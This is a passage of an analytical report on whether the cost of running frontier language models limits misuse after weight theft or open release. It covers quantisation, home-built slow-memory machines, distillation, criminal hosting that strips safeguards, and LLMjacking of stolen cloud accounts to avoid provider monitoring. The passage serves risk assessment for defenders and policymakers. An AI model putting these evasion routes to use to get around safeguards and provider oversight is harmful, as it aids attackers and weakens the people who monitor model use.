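Electricity isn't the main problem in China. Fortune (2026) reports that power costs less there than in many parts of the United States, and that heavy investment in power stations and transmission has made it easier to add data centres. Chinese buyers have also been willing to pay for chips they can't get legally. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers entering China from Malaysia, but only $0.6 billion leaving Malaysia for China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's median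 estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Moonshot's experience with K3 is good evidence of how the shortage affects a company with plenty of customers and investors. Moonshot raised $500 million in late 2025, and its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year by March 2026. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) adds that some business customers had committed or prepaid tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computing power.

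This was not enough when K3 came out in July. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on July 19, days after opening the model to customers. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) attributes the pause to demand that overwhelmed the company's computing capacity. Moonshot said demand had come close to the limits of its capacity within 48 hours. Existing subscribers kept their access, and the company promised to admit new ones in batches as it added capacity. Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026) reports that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

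The pause suggests that Moonshot struggled to serve the public, which is a much larger job than most of the uses priced above. Moonshot might still have been able to run a few hundred copies for one important customer without difficulty. Its shortage also doesn't limit anyone else once the weights are public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko (2026) interviewed for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that an open release lets other companies run the model on hardware they already own.

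China as a whole has far more capacity than Moonshot. If 660,000 H100s are a third of the country's total, the total is about two million. K3 needs about 20 H100s, so we can roughly count 20 of them as one eight-chip B300 server and compare the large projects with the national supply:

| Project using K3 | Servers | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies working as engineers | 4,200 | about 4% |
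| Reading all the messages of 1.4 billion people | 18,000 | about 18% |
| The same, with a small model choosing 1% of people | about 200 | under 1% |
| 1,000,000 copies working as engineers | 42,000 | about 42% |

The estimates of the total and of each server's speed could each be wrong by a factor of two or more, and companies are already using most of those chips. Still, the Chinese government could probably find enough chips for any of these projects except the last if it considered the project important.

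China couldn't easily run a stolen American model on the same scale as the United States, because stealing the weights wouldn't give it more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If both countries used the same model to speed up military or AI research, the United States could run several times as many copies. Running costs therefore limit how much a rival of this size gains from theft relative to the victim, but they don't stop it from using the stolen model.

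The limit may also tighten. The United States began restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in November, and people familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. That forecast is about developing new models, but a company that trains and serves models on the same chips must do less of one to do more of the other.

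### Where the cost stops someone

The table below rates each of the three costs of a model like K3, at late-2026 prices, as a barrier to each of these actors. The barrier "holds" if the actor probably couldn't meet the cost, "weakens" if the actor could meet it only partly or with difficulty, and "fails" if the cost would make little difference. The entries are judgements based on the budgets above and assume the actor already has the weights.

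| Actor | Minimum hardware | Cost per task | Cost at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or small terrorist cell | Weakens: can rent a server for days or weeks but rarely buy one | Fails for most tasks; holds if a task needs many thousands of attempts | Holds, except where a small model is good enough |
| Terrorist group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo | Fails | Fails | Weakens: could run 100 copies for years but would struggle to pay for 1,000 |
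| Large ransomware gang | Fails | Fails | Weakens: could pay for thousands of attacks but must find the servers |
| Small state | Fails, unless sanctions block both purchase and rental | Fails | Weakens: has the money for surveillance but may lack chips, and can't afford 100,000 engineers |
| China | Fails | Fails | Weakens: can run very large projects but fewer copies than the United States |

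## Can attackers avoid the full cost?

The budgets above assume that an actor pays normal prices for chips fast enough to run a model well. There are several ways to pay less, and people found some within days of the leak of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. Other people soon ran it on a phone and, at roughly one token every ten seconds, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that costs less than $100.

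Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, made the LLaMA models small enough for laptops. The smallest had 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on most laptops. The largest had 65 billion and shrank from 130 gigabytes to about 40, which an expensive laptop could hold.

Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, about 390 times the size of the one Gerganov ran. Moonshot already stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits, so that size already reflects the saving that put LLaMA on laptops. But someone who gets K3 running cheaply gains much more, because K3 was close to the best model when it came out, while the LLaMA that ran on laptops was far weaker than the best models of its time.

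### How far the weights can shrink

The first cuts in precision cost little quality and the later ones cost a lot. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) measured this on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, using eight standard tests:

| Bits per expert weight | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 72.7% |
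| 3 | 19.3 GB | 70.9% |
| 2.5 | 16.1 GB | 68.4% |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 62.6% |
| 1.75 | 11.7 GB | 59.0% |

Reducing precision from 16 bits to 3 cut memory use by 80% and lowered the score by about 2 points. Going from 3 bits to 2 saved another 6 gigabytes but lowered the score by 8 more points, even with a method that gives some experts more bits than others.

The damage also varies by task. When every expert had exactly 2 bits per weight, Mixtral lost 7 points on everyday physical reasoning but 25 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This would matter more to someone who wants a model for difficult technical work than to someone who wants it to write e-mails.

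Newer methods lose less accuracy. The one in *RTAQ* (2026) uses about 2 bits per expert weight and kept 97.7% of the average accuracy of two Alibaba models on tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming. Its largest loss on any one test was 7.4 points, while rival methods lost 16.5 to 35.4 points on their worst tests. But compression seems to reach a limit not far below 2 bits. Although the method in *ProQuant* (2026) beat its competitors at 1.5 bits, it reduced a model's average score from about 81 to 67.3.

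Cutting K3's experts from 4.25 bits per weight to 2.25, including the scaling factors, would shrink the model from about 1.56 terabytes to 0.88. It would then fit on four B300 chips instead of eight, and the rent would fall from about $66 an hour to $33. The model would hardly run faster for a single user, because most of the data the chips read for each token comes from the part of the model that Moonshot keeps at 16 bits. They would still read about 125 gigabytes per token, down from 137.

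Halving the rent is useful but doesn't change who can afford K3. Quantising a stolen private model might save more if its developer stores the weights at 8 or 16 bits, but the thief would have to do this without the developer's help and check how much skill the model had lost.

### Slow memory

Attackers can save more by accepting a slow model. A mixture-of-experts model reads only a small part of its weights for each token, so the rest can be stored in memory that is far cheaper than an AI chip's.

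Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes a hobbyist who ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on a workstation with one RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The hobbyist stored most of the model in second-hand sticks of Optane, a discontinued Intel memory product. These were much cheaper than ordinary computer memory but two or three times slower. The hobbyist measured an output speed of about 4 tokens a second.

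The arithmetic makes that speed believable. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so 4 tokens a second means reading some 64 gigabytes a second. One B300 can read 8,000. Left running all day, the workstation would produce:

> 4 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 350,000 tokens a day

That is about 260,000 words, or several novels.

K3 now runs on similar equipment. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, reports that a home-built machine reached 3.11 tokens a second in November, after its builder added two older graphics cards and moved nearly half the model into faster memory. Other people keep most of the weights on a disk and load the experts as needed. Willison (2026) collected several examples from March, including K2.5 at about 1.7 tokens a second on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. A volunteer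 project, gavamedia's *deltafin*, does the same for K3 on a single Mac and downloads experts only when needed, so the user doesn't have to download the whole file first.

The low speed matters more for some jobs than for others. The table compares the home-built K3 machine with the sixteen chips on which vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user. It counts only the time spent writing.

| Job | Output tokens | Home-built machine | Sixteen data-centre chips |
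|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| One long cyberattack | 1 million | 3.7 days | 2.4 hours |
| Eight weeks of advice | 5.6 million | 21 days | 13 hours |
| Conversations with ten million people | 20 billion | 204 years | 5.4 years |

Someone who wants written advice can tolerate five minutes per answer, and the machine could write all 5.6 million tokens well within the eight weeks. But if the model reasoned for four times the length of each answer, the same advice would take 104 days. To finish in time, the user would have to ask about half as many questions or reduce the reasoning. Planning, translation and writing software offline would also work at this speed. The machine would be too slow for live conversation and poorly suited to a network attack, where the model has to react to what it finds and a job that takes days gives the victim longer to notice.

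A home-built machine also needs no cloud provider, so no company can check the customer or keep a record of what the model wrote. A small group may value this privacy more than the money saved. The builder needs some skill with hardware and software, but hobbyists post their parts lists and settings and answer questions.

The trick doesn't work at scale. Matching one eight-chip server that produces 1,200 tokens a second would take nearly 390 of these machines. Optane is also no longer made, so a large buyer would soon run out of second-hand parts.

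### Training a cheaper copy

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The attacker pays to run the large model only until the small one is trained, then uses the small one for as long as they like. For a campaign that needs billions of tokens, this could be much cheaper than running the large model throughout.

Ten days after LLaMA leaked, Stanford researchers tried training its smallest version to imitate one of OpenAI's models. They bought 52,000 example answers from the OpenAI model for less than $500 and spent under $100 on training. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in a small blind comparison. But Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained this way mostly copied the original model's style. Human raters judged them too favorably at first,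 but on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the imitations closed little of the gap in ability with the original.

Students do better when they learn from a teacher's full reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 outputs from R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
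|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large student was a twentieth of R1's size and scored about nine-tenths as high. The small one did little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek started from capable models that other companies had already trained, so distillation can't account for all of these results.

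Suppose that someone with K3's weights wanted to repeat this, and that each of the 800,000 outputs averaged 5,000 tokens. K3 would have to write 4 billion tokens, which would take one eight-chip server about 39 days at 1,200 tokens a second and cost some $61,000 in rent. Training the student is the smaller expense:

> training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
>
> 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion × 2 passes ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

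At an assumed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same server would finish in three and a half days, for less than $6,000. The total of about $67,000 is beyond most individuals but trivial for a ransomware gang. The student model would then run on a single good graphics card. Its size is only slightly above the 30 billion parameters that Puri uses as the limit for models that run on cheap hardware.

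People who don't have the weights are also trying to distil models by sending them questions. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that Google regularly detects coordinated campaigns to do this to its models, some with more than 100 million prompts. At K3's price, 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.5 million. Copying a wide range of abilities is therefore expensive, but 800,000 well-chosen examples may be enough to copy a narrower set.

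Distillation helps most with uses that were already cheap to run on small models, such as fraud and propaganda. It helps least where the large model's advantage is knowledge of rare facts or judgement in unfamiliar situations, because a small model stores fewer facts and learns mainly what its training examples show. Someone who wants help with a weapon would probably do better to ask the large model directly, since they need only a few million tokens.

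### Renting, and letting someone else host

Renting a server avoids the purchase price, but the renter gives up some secrecy. The cloud company has the renter's payment details and can see that they are using eight of its most expensive chips, even if it doesn't read the model's output. This is a serious drawback for someone with stolen weights, because the file itself is evidence of the theft. Running an open-weight model arouses no suspicion, because thousands of companies do the same.

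A user doesn't need to rent a server if somebody else already runs the model. One argument from counterterrorism research is that a model's size is only a logistical obstacle and shouldn't count as a safety feature, because it stops protecting anyone once one party with enough money runs the model for others. That host could remove the model's safeguards, operate from a country that doesn't interfere, and give access to anyone with an account. Users would get a near-frontier model without owning chips or knowing how to set them up.

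Sharing a server among many users would greatly reduce the cost for each. An eight-chip server producing 1,200 tokens a second generates about 104 million tokens a day, enough to give 1,000 people 100 answers each. Renting it costs about $1,600 a day, or $48 per person per month. The real figure would be higher, because users don't spread their questions evenly over the day and a reasoning model generates many more tokens than appear in its answers. Even at five times the price, a month of the service would cost each user less than renting a private server for four hours.

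However, police can cut off every customer at once by seizing the host's server or persuading the company that owns it to drop the host. Customers must also trust a criminal, or possibly an undercover officer, with a record of everything they ask. People who want help with fraud may accept that risk more readily than people planning a mass killing. A government or gang that had stolen a private model would have reason not to sell access, since a public service would reveal the theft and give away its advantage. The argument that attackers can rely on a host is therefore much stronger for open-weight models, which a host can offer without giving up a secret or an advantage. It also weakens the case that an open model's size keeps poor users in particular from misusing it, because only the host needs the money to run it.

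### Computing that the victim pays for

Criminals also run heavy computing jobs on other people's cloud accounts, leaving the victims with the bill. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) calls this cloud resource hijacking. The jobs used to be mostly cryptocurrency mining but now include AI. The security company found that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose 171% in the year to June 2026.

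Security companies use the term LLMjacking for criminals' use of a victim's paid access to language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) quotes the higher figures from the same investigation, which are more than $100,000 in a single day for some victims and a total of $1 million for others before they cut off the intruders.

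Much of this access goes to paying customers. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes an underground service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google's investigators linked the service to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The service's price is close to the $48 a month that a criminal host would need to charge to cover the rent for K3, so such a host might find customers without stealing any computing.

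Most of these cases involve models that a company already hosts, so the intruder doesn't need the weights but does face the provider's monitoring and the model's safeguards. An attacker can avoid both by running their own copy on a victim's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, appears to have installed open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. In a separate case in April, an intruder set up powerful graphics chips at a victim's expense. Neither case shows that anyone has run a model as large as K3 this way, and a small model might need only one chip.

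For an attacker doing this with K3, getting the chips would be harder than covering the cost. The largest daily bills that Google found were enough to rent more than 60 suitable servers, but cloud companies limit how many chips a customer can use. According to Mitchell, the intruder in one of Google's cases had to ask for a higher limit on graphics hardware.

Heavy use also attracts attention. In May 2026 an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a stolen account in two minutes before automatic limits slowed the traffic. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) lists signs of such use, including sudden jumps in volume, unusual models and activity outside working hours. A patient intruder who ran one server might go undetected for longer. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) notes that research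 organisations already use so much computing that an extra AI job is easy to miss, and that some of UNC6508's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

Stealing computing power comes closer than any other route to letting an attacker with little money run a model at scale. A million dollars' worth of tokens would pay for K3 to hold a conversation with each of ten million people, if the thief could use it all before losing access. Keeping a large operation going is much harder. Running 1,000 copies of K3 for a year costs about $70 million at hosted prices, so every five days a gang would need a new victim as profitable as the worst cases in Google's investigation. Stolen accounts are also getting more expensive. Mitchell reports that the average underground price of logins for AI services more than doubled in 2026.

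## How long does a cost barrier last?

An attacker who can't afford to run a model, and can't find a way around the cost, can wait for it to fall. The length of the wait depends on whether the attacker needs that particular model or only its level of ability. The cost of running a particular set of weights falls slowly, as chips and serving software improve. The cost of a given level of ability falls much faster, because developers keep releasing smaller or more efficient models that reach it.

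DeepSeek released two versions of its open-weight model V4 Flash in 2026, the first in April and the second on July 31. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), they have the same size and price, but the April version scored 40 on the firm's overall index of ability and the July version scored 50. Kimi K3, which has nearly ten times as many parameters, scored 57. Someone who had rented a server to run the April version could switch to the July version and get a much better model for the same rent.

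### The same weights get cheaper slowly

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. Gomes quotes the same rate from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, along with a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency. With a 30% yearly fall, a job that costs $1 million today would still cost $490,000 in two years.

Software can make running costs fall faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that speculative decoding raises a server's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but an operator gets that gain only once. Newer chips also run AI agents better than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle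 about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so 30% a year may be too low for long agent tasks.

Chip rental prices don't always fall when hardware costs do. 2ooks' *GPU and Compute Economics*, a set of notes on the chip market, records that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour within six months. Someone who then signed a new contract would have paid 38% more to run the same model on the same chips.

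The price of a private model usually stays the same for customers after release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing it. A larger exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, by 80%. Even so, Joos (2026) reports in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* that Deepseek's new V4 Flash scored within a point of Luna and cost about 60% less per task.

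### The same ability gets cheaper fast

In early 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability fell on six tests. For each test, it took the score of an earlier model, found the cheapest model that matched or beat that score at each date, and fitted a steady rate of decline to the prices. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. In March 2023, matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted rate of decline for the 33% score was 40-fold a year.

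The AI Index reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's data show the price of matching GPT-3.5's score falling from $20 to 7 cents over the same months, also about 280-fold, so the two figures are probably based on the same prices.

Price per token can overstate how much running costs have fallen, because newer models often write many more tokens. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues included them and measured the cost of running a whole test instead. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME problems. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points, and the plausible range included no fall.

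*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also priced whole tasks and found a much faster decline, about 64-fold a year. The post compares GPT-4's June 2023 version, which cost about 60 cents on a set of unusual programming problems, with an open model from Meta that later got the same score for 0.14 cents.

| Source | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | One token at a given score, to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
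| AI Index, quoted by Gomes | GPT-3.5-level output, 2022 to 2024 | About 19-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | One coding task at a given score | About 64-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a given score, 2024 to 2025 | Roughly 5-fold to 10-fold |

The lower figures from Gundlach and colleagues are the safest guide to how long a cost barrier lasts, because an attacker has to pay for the whole job and most of the best models now reason at length. But their average covers a wide range. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Abilities that models have only just gained seem to get cheaper fastest, and they are the main reason to worry about theft.

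Gundlach and colleagues also split the decline into its causes. They compared private models with open-weight ones, which many companies host and which therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. For GPQA Diamond, the result is roughly:

> 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (better models and methods) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3-fold a year

Competition among providers lowers the price customers pay, but not the cost of running a model on a private server. Excluding the effect of competition, the cost of reaching a given score falls about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME problems. Most of that decline comes from better models, so a thief who keeps using the same stolen model misses most of it.

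Prices within a market tier have fallen more slowly than the average price of a fixed level of ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, equivalent to falling by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates understate how fast the cost of a fixed level of ability fell, because the models in each tier also improved.

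### What o3's score costs now

The early argument for a cost barrier relied on o3's price of about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, for that price, OpenAI's preview model made 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, wrote 5.7 billion tokens in total and scored 87.5%. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle.

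Nobody knows exactly what the expensive run cost, because OpenAI never published a price for that version. *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* (BusinessGhana, 2025) reported that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had raised its estimate to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle. The foundation now estimates $4,560, based on the price of a related model, o3-pro.

On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% on the same test for 2 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). The price for the hundred puzzles fell from $456,000 to $2 in 19 months, a drop of about 230,000-fold, or 150,000-fold from the original $3,000 a puzzle. The 2025 forum post had assumed a fall of only tenfold a year.

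The minimum hardware for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is also modest. The model's file size is 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*), so the weights fit on one B300 chip, which rents for about $8 an hour.

Some of this fall in cost comes from training for the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies now tune their systems to the logic of these puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which The Decoder says scored only 41% at its low setting.

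V4 Flash scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's later and harder set of puzzles in the same format, for 4 cents a puzzle. In 2024, the foundation had thought the o3 preview might score below 30% on that set even at its expensive setting, so V4 Flash has probably learned more than the answers to one kind of puzzle. But small models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3, which has a completely different format. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 5.8% for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's October update, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. An ability can become almost free within two years once developers know how to train for it, but cheap models may be slow to gain one that developers haven't yet aimed at.

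### Calculating the wait

If a price falls by the same factor every year, the wait is:

> years until affordable = log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly price factor)

Suppose a job costs $1 million and an attacker has $10,000. The price has to fall 100-fold before the attacker can afford it. If prices fall tenfold a year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(10) = 2 years. At threefold a year it takes about four years, and at 40-fold about fifteen months. If the attacker runs the same weights and only hardware improves, the price falls 1.43-fold a year and the wait is almost thirteen years.

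The table applies the formula to this case and to two of the larger projects priced earlier.

| Job and budget | 1.43-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million job, $10,000 budget | 12.9 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 15 months |
| 10,000 cyberattacks at $168 each, $10,000 budget | 14.4 years | 4.7 years | 2.2 years | 17 months |
| 1,000 copies of K3 for a year at $70 million, $30 million budget | 2.4 years | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |

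The wait depends on the logarithm of the cost, so a large error in the cost estimate changes the wait less than proportionally. If costs fall tenfold a year and the job costs $10 million instead of $1 million, the attacker waits three years instead of two. The rate of decline matters more, and it is hard to predict. Estimates in the studies above differ by a factor of ten or more, and all of them describe past declines.

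A gang whose budget doubles every year can afford to run the model sooner, because its budget grows while the price falls. If the price falls tenfold a year, the two-year wait shrinks to about eighteen months.

### Waiting for an open model

A low price on a private model doesn't help an attacker much if the developer refuses harmful requests. An attacker who can't steal the model's weights has to wait for an open model of similar ability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best private ones by four months on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

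The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests to measure the time between the first private model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it. The gap was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can't train on private questions as easily. However, the analysis is also biased towards a longer gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. For cyberattacks, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months.

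An attacker without stolen weights must wait until an open model can do the job and until running it is affordable, so the longer wait determines when the attacker can act. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall about twofold in four months and sevenfold in ten. If open models take ten months to catch up, a job that now costs less than seven times the attacker's budget should be affordable by the time an open model can do it, so cost adds no delay. The $1 million job would take two years to come within the $10,000 budget, so cost adds more than a year.

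Some attackers want to run the model at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, sold for under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. A 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests than large ones, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

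More recent scores suggest a similar lag, at the long end of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 18 gigabytes, so they would fit on the 32-gigabyte card in Epoch AI's study. Gomes notes that Alibaba released small models from this family with compressed versions for people to run themselves. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). That puts it 10 to 12 months behind, although its score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

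A more expensive personal computer can run a larger model. noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* describes free software that ran the April version of V4 Flash on a machine with 96 to 128 gigabytes of memory, by cutting the model's experts to 2 bits per weight. Nobody had yet confirmed that the software worked with the July version. If it does, the machine's owner gets the July version's improvements without buying anything.

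### What could slow the decline

Demand for AI output is growing faster than the supply of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. It measured supply as the number of tokens the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Even the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity that Epoch AI reported in November is less than half the growth in demand. The demand figure is rough because it relies partly on Google's traffic and on guesses about how heavily software engineers use AI.

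If demand for computing power outruns supply, renting it may become more expensive, and the same model could then cost more to run. Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller ones, which improve fast enough to soon match today's best models. A shortage would therefore mainly delay attackers who need the most capable models available.

Long agent tasks would be affected most because they use so much of the chips' fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Longer inputs take more processing, and the chips must also reread the stored record for every output token. Better model design, such as K3's memory-saving layers, can offset some of this slowdown.

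The best open models are also getting larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, while K3's file is 1.56 terabytes. The hardware needed to run Moonshot's newest open model therefore tripled in about three months. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to TokenFeed's *DeepSeek ships 1.6T parameter model for less than a cup of coffee*. The newest models also often use more tokens per task, so matching the best available score has become more expensive, even as matching older scores has become cheaper.

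Which of these trends matters depends on the harm. A known laboratory procedure doesn't get harder when models improve, so a person who needs help with it benefits from the full fall in price. But a network's defences can improve along with the models. If companies use the best private models to find and fix their weaknesses, an attacker may need a model nearly as good, and the price of such models has been rising.

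### What a year or two is worth to defenders

The waiting-time formula also gives the length of a defender's head start. If prices fall tenfold a year, a company with 100 times an attacker's budget can afford each new use of AI two years before the attacker can. A large software company could spend that time searching its products for flaws. A hospital or a volunteer maintainer of free software has no such advantage over a ransomware gang with hundreds of millions of dollars.

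Heavy spending on tests can also give early warning. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task only when an evaluator spends $1 million, the evaluator learns about two years ahead what an attacker with $10,000 will be able to do. Cheap tests don't give this warning, because almost anyone with the weights can already afford to do what the model did in the test. A run at AISI's usual limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus.

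What defenders can do in that time varies. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, but customers may take much longer to install the fix, and some industrial equipment runs on old software for decades. Two years would be enough to protect many widely used programs if someone paid for the work. Policymaking is slower, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) warns that frontier abilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which leaves regulators few options.

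Biological defences take longest to build, so a delay would help most there. The first COVID-19 vaccine to win approval after a full trial took just under a year from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation in public buildings can take many years. But eight weeks of advice from K3 costs $84 in output, which almost any group could already afford, so the cost of using an open model would not delay a project that needs only advice. It would delay only a project that needs a great deal of original research. Having a hundred copies of K3 write for a year costs $2.4 million, so a group with $24,000 would have to wait about two years if prices fell tenfold a year.

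## Should developers and governments count on running costs for protection?

A developer that counts on high running costs could spend less on guarding a model's weights, because a thief would struggle to use them, or could publish the weights, because few people could afford to run them. But nobody can recall weights after a theft or a release, and the cost of using their capabilities keeps falling.

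### What a thief needs besides the weights

For a study of how developers can keep thieves from taking their weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything that makes a model expensive: the computation, the data and the training methods. Someone who steals them needs only two more things to abuse the model freely, which RAND calls "eminently feasible". One is the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The other is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (The study converts this to $0.0065 per word, but that is roughly the price of a thousand words.)

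A price of half a cent per thousand tokens fits a busy commercial service better than a lone thief. Someone who runs K3 for a single user on sixteen rented chips pays about 31 cents per thousand tokens, some 60 times as much. Eight weeks of advice would still cost only about $1,700 at that price, so RAND's assumption holds for small jobs, but it understates the difficulty for a thief who wants to run thousands of copies.

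RAND also counts a model's size in the defender's favour, because large models are harder to steal, not because they are expensive to run. The best models take up terabytes, so the developer has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy as it is being transferred out.

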